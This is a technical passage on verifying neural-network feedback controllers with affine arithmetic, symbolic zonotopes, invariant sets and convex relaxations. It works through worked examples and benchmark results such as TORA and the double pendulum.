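To continue in affine arithmetic, the program must merge those two functions into one affine form. For the second small network with $\alpha=0$, the bounds are $0.5x-0.5$ and $0.5x+0.5$, which merge into $0.5\varepsilon_1+0.5\varepsilon_4$. This form has the exact range $[-1,1]$ but keeps only half of the output's dependence on $x$. Subtracting the input from it gives ±1, twice the ±0.5 that plain affine arithmetic gives. A new backward pass for the difference, with $\alpha=0.5$, would also give ±0.5. CROWN can choose the best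 slopes for each quantity it bounds, while affine arithmetic computes a single form that later steps can reuse.

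## Keeping dependence around the control loop

A controller stabilises a plant because its command depends on the state. Suppose a deviation $x$ grows by 20% per control step when left alone, and the network computes the command $u=-0.7x$. The next deviation is

$$x' = 1.2x + u = 0.5x,$$

so the loop halves it at every step. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the exact range of the command is $[-0.7,0.7]$. A program that passes only this range to the plant computes $[-1.2,1.2]+[-0.7,0.7]=[-1.9,1.9]$. After ten steps its bound is 613, although the deviation would reach only 6.2 without any controller.

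The proof fails when the program adds the two ranges, because it then treats the command as a disturbance that can push the state outwards as easily as inwards. A better network verifier would not help, since the bound on the network was already exact. For a plant $x'=ax+u$ and a controller $u=-kx$, the true deviation shrinks if $|a-k|<1$. The interval bound shrinks only if $|a|+|k|<1$, which is possible only for a plant that is stable without a controller.

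An affine form preserves the command's dependence on the state $x$. Suppose the network's linear approximation is $u=-0.7x+0.1\eta$, with a new noise symbol $\eta$ at each step. The bound $r$ on the deviation then becomes $0.5r+0.1$ after each step and settles at 0.2. Halving the network's remainder, here 0.1, would halve this limit.

Trapiello and colleagues trace the coarse results of several earlier methods to the handover between separate programs for the plant and the network. The tool NNV, for example, combines two such analyses and loses the dependence when it switches between them. A method built on CROWN keeps the link between state and command within a step but drops it from one step to the next. Other researchers fit a polynomial to the whole network, which preserves the link, but they must repeat the fit for every output, and the amount of computation rises steeply with the number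 of inputs.

### The symbolic-zonotope algorithm

Trapiello and colleagues use one set of noise symbols for the whole loop. Their symbolic zonotopes each consist of a centre, a matrix of generators and a list of labels that identify the noise symbol for each column of the matrix. To add two symbolic zonotopes, the program adds the columns whose labels match and keeps the others unchanged.

The program first writes the starting states as affine forms with new symbols. It then repeats four operations at every step:

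1. **Safety check.** It tests whether the current zonotope touches the unsafe set, and stops if it does.
2. **Network.** It carries the state's affine forms through the layers and obtains the command $c+G\varepsilon+H\eta$, with new symbols $\eta$ from the activation functions.
3. **Plant.** It evaluates the plant's equations on the state, the command and the disturbances. Each disturbance gets a new symbol at every step.
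4. **Order reduction.** If the next state depends on more than $q$ symbols, it replaces the least important ones by fewer new symbols that cover the same values.

At the end, it also checks that the state has reached the goal, if the task has one.

If the requirement limits a weighted sum of the state variables, with weights $h$, the safety check needs only the sum's largest value over the zonotope. For generators $g_i$, this is

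$$h\cdot c + \sum_i |h\cdot g_i|.$$

For a single quantity, order reduction replaces $0.03\varepsilon_4+0.02\varepsilon_5$ with $0.05\varepsilon_6$. With several state variables, the simplest replacement is a box, which needs one new symbol per variable. The program keeps the symbols with the largest effect on the current state, since replacing them would discard the most dependence.

The algorithm is sound by induction on the fundamental invariant of affine arithmetic. Suppose that at step $k$ some assignment of values to the noise symbols makes the affine forms equal the true state. The network enclosure guarantees that, with the old symbols unchanged, the new symbols $\eta$ have values between −1 and 1 that make the command's form equal the true command. The actual disturbance determines the values of its own symbols, and the plant's remainder terms work the same way as the network's.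 The forms for step $k+1$ therefore also have an assignment that gives the true state. Order reduction preserves this property because the new symbols can take values that reproduce the terms they replaced. The starting state has such an assignment, so every later state does too, and each computed zonotope contains the true state.

Some methods for reducing a zonotope's order reshape the whole zonotope. A program that uses one must give new labels to all the generators it changes. Otherwise the zonotope's symbols might no longer match those in a stored command, even if the zonotope still contains every possible state.

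### Two small examples

Trapiello and colleagues illustrate one step with the plant

$$x^+ = \sin(x) - u + 0.1w,$$

where $x$ starts in $[0,1]$ and the disturbance $w$ lies between −1 and 1. The state is $0.5+0.5\varepsilon_1$. A network with two neurons gives the command $0.1+0.2\varepsilon_1-0.1\varepsilon_2$, and the chord approximation of the sine gives $0.45+0.42\varepsilon_1+0.03\varepsilon_4$, with coefficients rounded to two decimals. With $\varepsilon_5$ for the disturbance, the next state is

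$$0.35 + 0.22\varepsilon_1 + 0.1\varepsilon_2 + 0.03\varepsilon_4 + 0.1\varepsilon_5.$$

It lies within 0.45 of 0.35, or between −0.10 and 0.80.

If the program does not track that $\sin(x)$ and $u$ share $\varepsilon_1$, it must add their separate ranges. The sine then contributes 0.45, the command 0.3 and the disturbance 0.1, so the next state lies within 0.85 of 0.35. Sharing $\varepsilon_1$ reduces its coefficient from $0.42+0.2$ to $0.42-0.2$, which tightens the bound by 0.4. A perfect enclosure of the network would remove only the term $0.1\varepsilon_2$, tightening the bound a quarter as much.

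The second example concerns a command that the actuator holds for two shorter time steps:

$$x_1=-x_0+u, \qquad x_2=-x_1+u.$$

Both $x_0$ and $u$ lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives $[-2,2]$ for $x_1$ and $[-3,3]$ for $x_2$. Affine arithmetic writes $x_0=\varepsilon_1$ and $u=\varepsilon_2$, so the first step gives $-\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. The second gives $\varepsilon_1$, because the two uses of the command cancel, and the range of $x_2$ is therefore $[-1,1]$. Reusing $\varepsilon_2$ lets a program simulate the plant in steps much shorter than the control period without treating the held command as a new unknown at each step.

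Reusing the symbol of a constant sensor bias matters in the same way. Consider a machine whose position changes by $x'=x+u$ and whose controller overcorrects, with $u=-1.5(x+0.05\beta)$, where $0.05\beta$ is the sensor's constant bias in metres. This gives

$$x' = -0.5x - 0.075\beta.$$

If the machine starts at zero and every step uses the same $\beta$, the position error peaks at 0.075 metres and settles at 0.05, the size of the bias. If each step uses a new symbol instead, the bound rises towards $0.075(1+0.5+0.25+\dots)=0.15$ metres, three times the settled error for a constant bias.

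### Benchmark results in discrete time

Trapiello and colleagues tested the algorithm on discrete-time versions of problems from the 2021 edition of the verification competition. They replaced each differential equation with forward-Euler steps, which multiply the current rate of change by a short time and add the result to the state. All calculations used at most 200 noise symbols and ran on an ordinary laptop. The table gives the main results for a single starting set, without splitting.

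| System | Hidden neurons | Duration | Control period | Euler step | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3 × 100 | 20 s | 1 s | 0.001 s | Verified | 1.5 s |
| Unicycle car | 500 | 10 s | 0.2 s | 0.001 s | Verified | 21.4 s |
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 0.1 s | 0.001 s | Verified | 0.44 s |
| Double pendulum, D2 | 2 × 25 | 1 s | 0.05 s | 0.001 s | Violated | 2.1 s |
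| Double pendulum, D3 | 2 × 25 | 1 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | Unknown | – |

In TORA, a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring, and all four state variables must stay between −2 and 2. The calculation took 20,000 Euler steps but evaluated the network only 20 times, once per control period. The unicycle car had to reach a small region around its target after ten seconds despite a small disturbance. No other system in these tests had a disturbance.

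The cruise-control problem is the earlier example of a car that keeps its distance, with the same starting ranges and safety condition. The lead car's wide range of starting positions adds no linearisation error in the plant, because the plant is linear in position. The plant's only nonlinear term is air drag, which depends on speed, and speed is known much more precisely.

The length of the Euler step can change the verification result. The discretised TORA loop was unstable and broke its limits after three seconds with a one-second step, but it was stable and safe with steps of 0.01 or 0.001 seconds. The single pendulum had to satisfy its limits at all times after 0.5 seconds. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the first check was at 0.55 seconds and every check passed, but with steps of 0.001 seconds, the guarantee began only at 0.516 seconds and did not cover the 15 steps from 0.501 to 0.515.

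The program proved that the controller fails for two versions of the double pendulum, D1 and D2. An over-approximation can prove this when it lies entirely outside the permitted region, because the true state must then be outside too. The violation occurred after 0.25 seconds in D1 and 0.278 seconds in D2, which used a shorter Euler step.

The analysis of D3 was inconclusive. Its four starting ranges are all 0.3 wide, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 in D1 and D2. Remainders grow with the square of the width, so D3's first remainders can be roughly two to nine times as large. The loop then feeds the wider set back into the network and the plant, which produces still larger remainders at the next step. Trapiello and colleagues report that the accumulated error kept growing until the computed sets could neither confirm the limits nor prove a violation. They later verified D3 by splitting the starting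 set.

### Enclosing the motion between samples

A proof about Euler steps applies to the physical plant only if it also bounds the discretisation error and covers the states between steps. Trapiello and colleagues did neither, though they chose steps short enough for the error to be negligible in practice. When steps are long, a check that skips what happens between them can miss an unsafe state. In the version of ACAS Xu that Clavière and colleagues analyse, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and they count as colliding if they come within 500 feet of each other. In a head-on encounter, the intruder can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than the one second between commands.

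Validated simulation, which Clavière and colleagues use for the plant, closes both gaps by enclosing the continuous motion. The car's delayed response to a command shows how this can work. Suppose the acceleration $a$ starts at zero, the command is 1 metre per second squared, and drag is negligible. Then

$$\dot a = -2a+2.$$

The program picks a trial range for the acceleration over the whole 0.1-second control step, such as $[0,0.2]$. Within that range, $\dot a$ lies between 1.6 and 2, so the acceleration changes by at most 0.2 and stays inside the range. This check proves, by a standard theorem on differential equations, that the range contains the true motion throughout the step. If the check fails, the program tries a larger range or a shorter step.

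The program then bounds the Euler error. By Taylor's theorem, the acceleration after 0.1 seconds is

$$a(0.1) = 0 + 0.1\times 2 + \frac{0.1^2}{2}\,\ddot a(\xi)$$

for some instant $\xi$ during the step. Here $\ddot a=-2\dot a$, which lies between −4 and −3.2, so the last term lies between −0.02 and −0.016. The result is $[0.180,0.184]$, or $0.182+0.002\varepsilon$ as an affine form. The true value is 0.1813. The plain Euler step gives 0.2, which is 10% too high and lies outside the enclosure. Steps 100 times shorter would make each error about 10,000 times smaller and increase the number of steps 100-fold, so the total error would fall by a factor of about 100.

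The model of Clavière and colleagues also accounts for computing time. The network reads the state at the start of one control period, and its command takes effect at the start of the next. An affine calculation can handle this delay by storing the affine form of the previous command, as it does for a delayed reading.

Some controllers, such as analog circuits, act continuously, so the command also changes between samples. To verify a network that acts this way, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, divide the states into cells and replace the network in each cell with a linear model whose error is bounded. Each model is valid only in a certain region, which the state must not leave during the time step. They estimate this region from simulations, enlarge it, compute the reachable set and check that it stays inside. If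 it doesn't, they enlarge the region and start again. The simulations only help with the guess, and the proof depends on the final check and a verified bound on the model's error.

One test of the method used an aircraft that steers along a taxiway from camera images, with a second neural network generating the images from the aircraft's position and heading. In earlier analyses of this system, raising the control frequency reduced the area that could be proved safe, because each additional network evaluation added an approximation error, even though a higher frequency usually improves a real controller. The 20,000 Euler steps for TORA avoided this problem because the command stayed the same for 1,000 steps at a time.

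### Safety for unlimited time

A run of reachable sets covers a fixed duration. If fifty sets prove the car safe for five seconds, nothing follows about the fifty-first step. A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant set, which the state can never leave once it is inside. For a control loop with sensor error $\nu$ and actuator error $w$, a set $S$ is invariant if

$$f(s,\;\pi(h(s)+\nu)+w)\in S$$

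for every state $s$ in $S$ and all errors within their bounds. One step is enough to check, because the next state is again in $S$ and the same argument applies to it. If $S$ contains no unsafe state, the system is then safe forever from any start in $S$.

Reachable sets can still cover the beginning of a run. If the first 50 steps are safe and the reachable set at step 50 lies inside a safe invariant set, the system stays safe for all future time. Checking invariance also makes it easier to keep the bounds tight, because errors accumulate over only one pass around the loop.

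The invariant set has to include a constant sensor bias as an additional variable, or the check will allow a different bias at each step. In the example of the overcorrecting machine, the smallest invariant interval for the position alone is ±0.15 metres for this reason. When the bias is constant, however, the sum $z=x+0.05\beta$ follows $z'=-0.5z$, so any limit on $|z|$ that holds at the start holds forever. Such a limit describes a tilted strip in the plane of position and bias.

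Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove invariance for continuous systems with linear bounds on the network. A vehicle with position $p$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $u$ shows the idea:

$$\dot p=v, \qquad \dot v=u, \qquad u=-6p-5v+0.1\eta.$$

The term $0.1\eta$ covers the network's deviation from a linear controller in the region of interest. No rectangle of positions and velocities around the origin is invariant, because a vehicle at the right edge with a positive velocity moves out. A tilted set works better. With $y_1=3p+v$ and $y_2=2p+v$, the equations become

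$$\dot y_1=-2y_1+0.1\eta, \qquad \dot y_2=-3y_2+0.1\eta.$$

The parallelogram in which both $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie between −0.1 and 0.1 is invariant by Nagumo's theorem, because the motion points inwards everywhere on its boundary. At the edge $y_1=0.1$, the first term moves $y_1$ inwards at a rate of 0.2, and the error can push it outwards at a rate of at most 0.1. The inward rate is 0.3 at the edge $y_2=0.1$, and the opposite edges behave in the same way. Any trajectory that starts in the parallelogram therefore has a position within ±0.2 and a velocity within ±0.5 at all later times.

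The proof fails if the program tracks only the command's range. Over the parallelogram, $u$ lies between −1.4 and 1.4. At the edge $y_1=0.1$, the velocity $v$ can be as high as 0.1, so the upper bound on $\dot y_1=3v+u$ is 1.7. Because this bound is positive, the program cannot rule out the state leaving through that edge.

For a nonlinear plant, Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the plant's partial derivatives over a region, combine them with the network's slopes, and only then multiply the result by the range of the state. This order preserves the controller's stabilising effect. The network bounds come from CROWN with equal upper and lower slopes, which gives the same kind of enclosure as an affine form. Sensor error enlarges the region over which CROWN must bound the network.

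Their test had eight state variables, for the positions and velocities of two vehicles in a plane. A network with 200 hidden neurons steered the leader, a conventional controller steered the follower, and small disturbances acted on both. The program verified a first invariant set in 0.38 seconds. It then evolved the bounds forwards and backwards in time to produce a nested family of 93 sets in 40 seconds. Every run that starts in the largest set approaches the smallest. The first set was small. It kept the leader's position within 0.06 units of its resting point, while the nearest obstacles were more than three units away. The first set therefore covers the end of the manoeuvre, and the approach past the obstacles needs a separate proof.

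### Invariant sets in work from 2026

The method of Harapanahalli and colleagues needs a candidate set to start from. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, search for one when the controller is fixed, for example because a manufacturer has submitted it for certification. They train an invertible neural network to change coordinates so that a cube in the new coordinates becomes invariant. The cube corresponds to a curved set of physical states. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then checks that one control step maps the cube into itself, so the proof of invariance does not rely on the training.

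The search succeeded for all 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a pole balanced on a cart, and five for a vertical-takeoff aircraft. An earlier method that normally adjusts the controller during the search found no invariant set when the controllers were fixed. For the pendulum, the median volume of the sets was 73% of what experts had specified as desirable. For the aircraft, which has six state variables, the volumes were only 0.016% to 0.025% of the desired one, although the sets extended across at least 16% of the desired range in every variable. They must therefore be very thin in some directions, and few starting states would fall inside them.

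The 45 proofs concern discrete-time models with exact readings and commands. Song and colleagues explain that a continuous plant needs an extra margin around the set to cover the plant's motion between samples. They suggest that this margin can be ignored when the control period is short, but a strict proof has to include it. If the discrete model is an Euler approximation, the one-step check must also cover the approximation error.

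Another way to define an invariant set is through a Lyapunov function $V$, which measures something like the system's energy and is zero only at the resting point. Li and colleagues show how to verify that all states with $V$ below a limit $\rho$ form an invariant set, even under disturbances. The verifier has to prove that

$$V(\text{next state}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(\text{current state}) + m,$$

where $\kappa$ is the fraction of energy lost per step and $m$ is the most that the disturbance can add. If the current value is at most $\rho$, the next is at most $(1-\kappa)\rho+m$, which is no more than $\rho$ as long as $m\le\kappa\rho$. With a loss of 10% per step, the disturbance may add up to a tenth of the limit each time.

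Alpha-beta-CROWN can bound the difference between the two sides of the decrease condition as a single quantity, with the network, the plant and $V$ all depending on the same state. This matters even for $x'=0.5x$ with $V=x^2$. On $[-1,1]$, the next value of $V$ lies in $[0,0.25]$ and the current one in $[0,1]$, so the separate ranges do not show a decrease. The difference is $-0.75x^2$, which is never positive. The verifier accepts only boxes as inputs, so Li and colleagues state the condition over a box around the set and exempt states where $V$ exceeds the set's limit. They also require the next state to remain in the box. For continuous time, the condition uses the rate of change of $V$, and the motion must point inwards wherever the set meets the edge of the box.

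*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses linear bounds for the plant in each cell of the state space and encodes the ReLU networks exactly as a mixed-integer problem, so only the plant contributes a linearisation error. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to train a barrier certificate and verify it at the same time. A barrier certificate is a function whose value separates the starting states from the unsafe ones by a boundary that the system cannot cross.

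None of these methods shows how large an invariant set could be at best, so a small result may reflect a weak controller or loose bounds. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, study a related problem in which the neural network is part of the plant model and any permitted command can be chosen at each step. They use bounds that are linear in the command to compute inner and outer approximations of the largest set within which some choice of commands can keep the state. If the state starts outside the outer approximation, no permitted commands can keep it within its constraints, so tighter bounds could not make a failed proof succeed there.

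## Where the linear approximation loses too much

When verification returns "unknown" for a safe controller, the computed set contains states that the loop can never reach. Affine arithmetic adds such states for four reasons: some functions curve, some have kinks, a zonotope can take only certain shapes, and the program treats remainder terms as independent unknowns.

### Curvature

Let $x=\varepsilon_1$. The minimax line for the parabola $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ is horizontal, so the square becomes

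$$x^2 \;\to\; 0.5+0.5\varepsilon_2.$$

The range $[0,1]$ is exact, but the result no longer contains $\varepsilon_1$, so all dependence on $x$ is lost. If the program computes the square again, it gets $0.5+0.5\varepsilon_3$. The difference between the two squares is then $0.5\varepsilon_2-0.5\varepsilon_3$, with the range $[-1,1]$, although the true difference is zero.

In a single formula, a programmer can avoid this by computing the square once and reusing it. That doesn't work in a control loop when the two squares come from different components. Suppose a force on the plant grows with $x^2$ and the network has learned to cancel it. The plant model squares $x$ directly, but the network approximates the square with many neurons, so there is no common expression to reuse.

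How much dependence survives depends on where the input lies. For $x=m+r\varepsilon_1$, the minimax line gives

$$x^2 \;\to\; m^2+\tfrac{r^2}{2}+2mr\,\varepsilon_1+\tfrac{r^2}{2}\,\varepsilon_2,$$

so the remainder is $r/(4|m|)$ times as large as the linear term. For the air drag on the following car, with a speed of $30.1\pm0.1$ metres per second, that is less than a tenth of a percent. At $m=0$ there is no linear term at all. Controllers often hold a plant near such a flat point. The cosine of a pendulum's angle is flat when the pendulum stands upright, for example, and an energy function is flat at its minimum.

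Smooth functions that change quickly cause a related problem. Some controllers blend two modes of operation with a sigmoid gate $\sigma(x/\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes the switch sharper. The gate's second derivative is proportional to $1/\tau^2$, so halving $\tau$ quadruples the remainder bound for the same input width. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that Taylor polynomials of any degree can cover such a gate only up to a certain input width, so raising the degree does not always help. The limit is tightest for a set centred on the switching point, where the largest half-width at high degrees is about $\pi\tau$.

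### Kinks and saturation

For a ReLU whose input lies in $[-r,r]$, the rule from the network calculation gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r\varepsilon_1)\;\to\; \tfrac{r}{4}+\tfrac{r}{2}\,\varepsilon_1+\tfrac{r}{4}\,\varepsilon_2.$$

When a ReLU's input ranges over $[-r,\,r]$, its minimax affine approximation has range $[-r/2,\,r]$, while the true range is $[0,\,r]$. The affine range is 50% too wide for every $r$, because the approximation error shrinks only in proportion to the input width. In general, if a fraction $\theta > 0$ of the input interval lies above zero, the affine range is $2-\theta$ times as wide as the true one.

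A kink causes loss only when it lies inside the input interval. For an interval with centre $m$ and half-width $r$, the remainder coefficient is $(r^2-m^2)/(4r)$ when $r>|m|$ and zero otherwise. The table gives the remainder as a share of the linear coefficient.

| Function and centre of the input | $r=1$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ around 1 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| ReLU around 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
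| ReLU around 0.05 | 47.5% | 25% | 0% |

The neurons in a wide layer usually have kinks in different places. If the input range is ten times narrower, about a tenth as many neurons are unstable, and each has about a tenth of the remainder, so the total remainder falls roughly a hundredfold, as it would for a smooth function. The reduction is smaller when many neurons switch at the same state. In a network without biases, every first-layer neuron switches at zero, which is often where the controller tries to hold the plant.

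Actuator saturation behaves the same way because it can be written with ReLUs. If the command's range is centred on the limit, the remainder is a quarter of the range's half-width, however narrow that range is. A network that limits its output with tanh has no kink, but the remainder shrinks quadratically only when the input range is narrow compared with the bend in the curve.

### Shape

Suppose a vehicle drives 10 metres in a straight line, and its heading $\theta$ is uncertain by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, either way. Its possible final positions form an arc. With $\theta=0.5\varepsilon_1$, affine arithmetic gives

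$$10\cos\theta \to 9.39+0.61\varepsilon_2, \qquad 10\sin\theta \to 4.79\varepsilon_1+0.08\varepsilon_3.$$

These forms describe a rectangle whose front corners are 11.1 metres from the start, farther than the vehicle has driven. The rectangle also extends 1.2 metres behind the middle of the arc, so the calculation could not rule out a collision with another vehicle following at that distance.

A zonotope is convex, so one that contains the arc also contains the straight line between its ends and the region between that line and the arc. Zonotopes are also centrally symmetric, so a flat edge at the back requires a matching one at the front, which adds further points. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) uses the Dubins car, a standard model of a steered vehicle, to compare a zonotope method with one that can represent curved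 sets.

The two hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, illustrate the size of these effects. At least one output is always zero, so the possible output pairs form an L along the axes, which has no area. The smallest convex set containing the L is a triangle with an area of 0.5. The smallest centrally symmetric convex set containing it has an area of 1, and the hexagon that affine arithmetic computes has an area of 1.25. Convexity therefore adds 0.5, symmetry adds another 0.5, and the rule for ReLU adds the remaining 0.25.

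Sensor specifications can also describe a set of errors that affine forms can't represent exactly. If a satellite receiver is accurate to 1 metre in any direction, the possible errors form a disc. Separate noise symbols for the two coordinates give a square, whose corners are 1.41 metres from the centre. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of a box around a ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Additional noise symbols can trim the corners.

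Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, study this problem for image classifiers whose input set is a ball. They distinguish geometric loss, where the set of possible inputs to a layer's activations is too large, from functional loss, where the linear bounds on the activations are too loose for that set. Earlier methods enclosed those inputs in a box or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. Their method keeps the exact linear image of the previous layer's set and adapts the linear bounds to it, which improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% on five networks. A zonotope already keeps this linear image exactly, so it avoids that part of the geometric loss, but it still has to approximate the initial ball and the bent sets that the activations produce.

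### Remainder terms treated as independent

Suppose the plant adds $x^2$ to the next state and the network subtracts $|x|$, which it computes with two ReLUs. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the true result lies in $[-0.25,0]$. Affine arithmetic gives

$$(0.5+0.5\varepsilon_2)-(0.5+0.25\varepsilon_3+0.25\varepsilon_4)=0.5\varepsilon_2-0.25\varepsilon_3-0.25\varepsilon_4,$$

with the range $[-1,1]$, which is eight times too wide.

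The zonotope's shape does not cause this loss. With a single symbol $\eta$ for the variation in $|x|$, the two quantities become

$$|x| = 0.5+0.5\eta, \qquad x^2 \to 0.375+0.5\eta+0.125\eta'.$$

Their difference is $-0.125+0.125\eta'$, which has exactly the right range. The first calculation was looser because the program allows $\varepsilon_2$ to be 1 while $\varepsilon_3$ and $\varepsilon_4$ are −1. This combination is impossible because all three remainder symbols are functions of the original unknown and increase and decrease together: $\varepsilon_2=2\varepsilon_1^2-1$, and $\varepsilon_3$ and $\varepsilon_4$ both equal $2|\varepsilon_1|-1$.

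In a larger network, the effect grows with the number of unstable neurons. If neuron $i$ has remainder coefficient $\mu_i$ and output weight $w_i$, the bound includes $\sum_i |w_i|\mu_i$. The output error would equal this sum only if every neuron's approximation error reached its worst value at the same input.

### How the loss grows around the loop

A single step's excess may be harmless, but the next step starts from the enlarged set. Let $r$ be the radius of the bound on the state, meaning the largest deviation from the set point that it allows. A simple illustration of how the radius changes in one control step is

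$$r' = b + a\,r + c\,r^2.$$

Here $a$ describes the linear part of the closed loop, $c\,r^2$ the remainders from curvature, and $b$ the new sensor noise.

The plant whose square term the network has learned to cancel follows this rule. Suppose the plant has the terms $0.8x+x^2$ and the network subtracts $x^2$ exactly. The true deviation then shrinks by 20% per step from any starting point. Affine arithmetic computes the two squares separately, which adds a remainder of $r^2$, so $a=0.8$, $c=1$ and $b=0$. The computed radius shrinks only if $0.8r+r^2<r$, which requires $r<0.2$.

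| Step | Bound, starting from 0.19 | Bound, starting from 0.21 | True largest deviation, starting from 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.278 | 0.023 |
| 15 | 0.105 | 0.542 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.057 | 44 | 0.002 |

The two starting sets differ by about 10% and the loop is equally safe from both, but the proof succeeds for only one of them.

Sensor noise lowers this threshold. The change in radius per step is

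$$r'-r = c\,r^2-(1-a)\,r+b,$$

which is smallest at $r=(1-a)/(2c)$, where it equals $b-(1-a)^2/(4c)$. If $b$ exceeds $(1-a)^2/(4c)$, which is 0.01 here, the radius grows at every step from any start. With $b=0.009$, the bound settles at 0.068 as long as it starts below 0.132. With $b=0.011$ it diverges, although the true deviation would settle below 0.055. Reducing the sensor noise by less than a fifth can therefore decide whether a long proof is possible.

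The bound can grow slowly at first, however. With $b=0.011$ and an initial radius of zero, it is 0.11 after 50 steps and 0.85 after 90, but passes 100 at step 94. A proof covering five seconds may therefore succeed even though the same calculation would fail for ten.

A kink at the set point is worse than curvature because its remainder is proportional to $r$. It increases $a$ instead of $c$, so starting from a smaller set does not help. Take the unstable plant $x'=1.2x+u$ and a network that computes the command

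$$u=-0.3\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big).$$

The controller's output equals $-0.3x$, so the true deviation shrinks by 10% per step. Affine arithmetic adds $0.15r$ for the two ReLU remainders, so the bound grows from $r$ to $0.9r+0.15r=1.05r$. After 50 steps the bound has grown more than elevenfold, whatever its starting width, while the true deviation has fallen to about half a percent of its initial value.

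The recursion is an illustration that leaves out much of what happens in a real verification. It reduces a set in several dimensions to one number, although a stable linear system can stretch the set in some directions before shrinking it. It keeps $a$ and $c$ constant, while a real loop is more nonlinear in some regions than in others. It also omits the losses from order reduction and any cancellation of a remainder in a later step, and it treats sensor noise as new at every step. A real calculation can therefore do better or worse than the recursion predicts.

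Xie and Alanwar measure such a threshold for complete calculations instead of deriving it from a formula. Their "certified wall" is the largest initial half-width for which the bounds stay below a fixed limit until the final step and the safety check succeeds. They find it by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval between a width that works and one that fails. Bisection is reliable here only if every set smaller than a working one also works, which was true in all their tests. The inconclusive analysis of D3, the double-pendulum test with the widest starting set, is consistent with such a limit. Trapiello and colleagues warn more generally that methods based on local approximations become considerably worse for large initial sets.

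### Limits of interval arithmetic for ReLU networks

Engineers cannot always avoid loose interval arithmetic bounds by training a network that is easy to analyse, as Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their example has three points on a line, $-2$, 0 and 2. The network's output must be negative around the outer points and positive around the middle one, for every deviation smaller than 1. Many ReLU networks satisfy this requirement, but interval arithmetic cannot fully prove it for any of them.

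The proof uses the borders at −1 and 1, where the output has to change sign and is therefore zero. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the computed bounds for some interval strictly between them contain that output. The bounds for some interval inside $(-1,1)$ therefore contain zero, so interval arithmetic cannot prove that the output is positive throughout that interval. They also prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. When the signs alternate along a row of nine such points, none of these networks has an interval proof, even for deviations of up to 0.5.

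The three-point limit does not apply to affine arithmetic. The network

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

is a counterexample. For $x=r\varepsilon_1$, the two ReLUs add up to $0.5r+0.25r\varepsilon_2+0.25r\varepsilon_3$, so the output lies in $[1-r,1]$ and is positive for every $r<1$. Around 2 and −2 both neurons are stable, and the output lies in $[-1-r,-1+r]$, which is negative. Interval arithmetic gives $[1-2r,1]$ around zero and fails once $r$ reaches 0.5.

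Even for interval arithmetic, the theorem rules out only complete proofs. Earlier work showed that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are accurate to within that tolerance. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a related construction for networks computed in floating-point arithmetic. In the three-point example, a network can have interval proofs for deviations up to 0.99, but not for all deviations below 1.

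### Limits of convex relaxations

A convex relaxation replaces the graph of each activation function with a convex set that contains it. Affine arithmetic is one such method, because it encloses each graph in a parallelogram. The tightest relaxation of a single ReLU is a triangle, with the lines 0 and $z$ below the graph and the chord above it. Salman and colleagues analyse a family of relaxations that includes DeepZ, so their limit also applies to affine arithmetic. However it chooses its lines, its bounds are never tighter than those from the best relaxation of each activation separately. Intersecting its bounds with those from interval arithmetic doesn't get around the limit, because interval arithmetic belongs to the same family.

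Salman and colleagues measured how much this can matter. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained to withstand attacks on images of handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, an exact solver with a one-hour time limit left 34.4% of the test images without a proof of correct classification. The tightest single-neuron relaxation left 61.6%, and a faster method with one pair of lines per neuron left 71.3%. How an engineer trains a network can matter more than the choice between relaxations. For a network of the same size trained to be easy to verify, the gap was much smaller, with the exact solver leaving 14.5% and the two relaxations 17.2% and 18.3%.

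Training cannot remove the loss completely. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. The simplest such network computes

$$\max(x,y)=y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y).$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, the upper line for the ReLU is $0.5+0.5(x-y)$. Adding $y$ gives $0.5+0.5x+0.5y$, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the maximum is never greater than 1. Affine arithmetic gives the same upper bound:

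$$\max(x,y)\;\to\;0.75+0.25\varepsilon_1+0.25\varepsilon_2+0.25\varepsilon_3.$$

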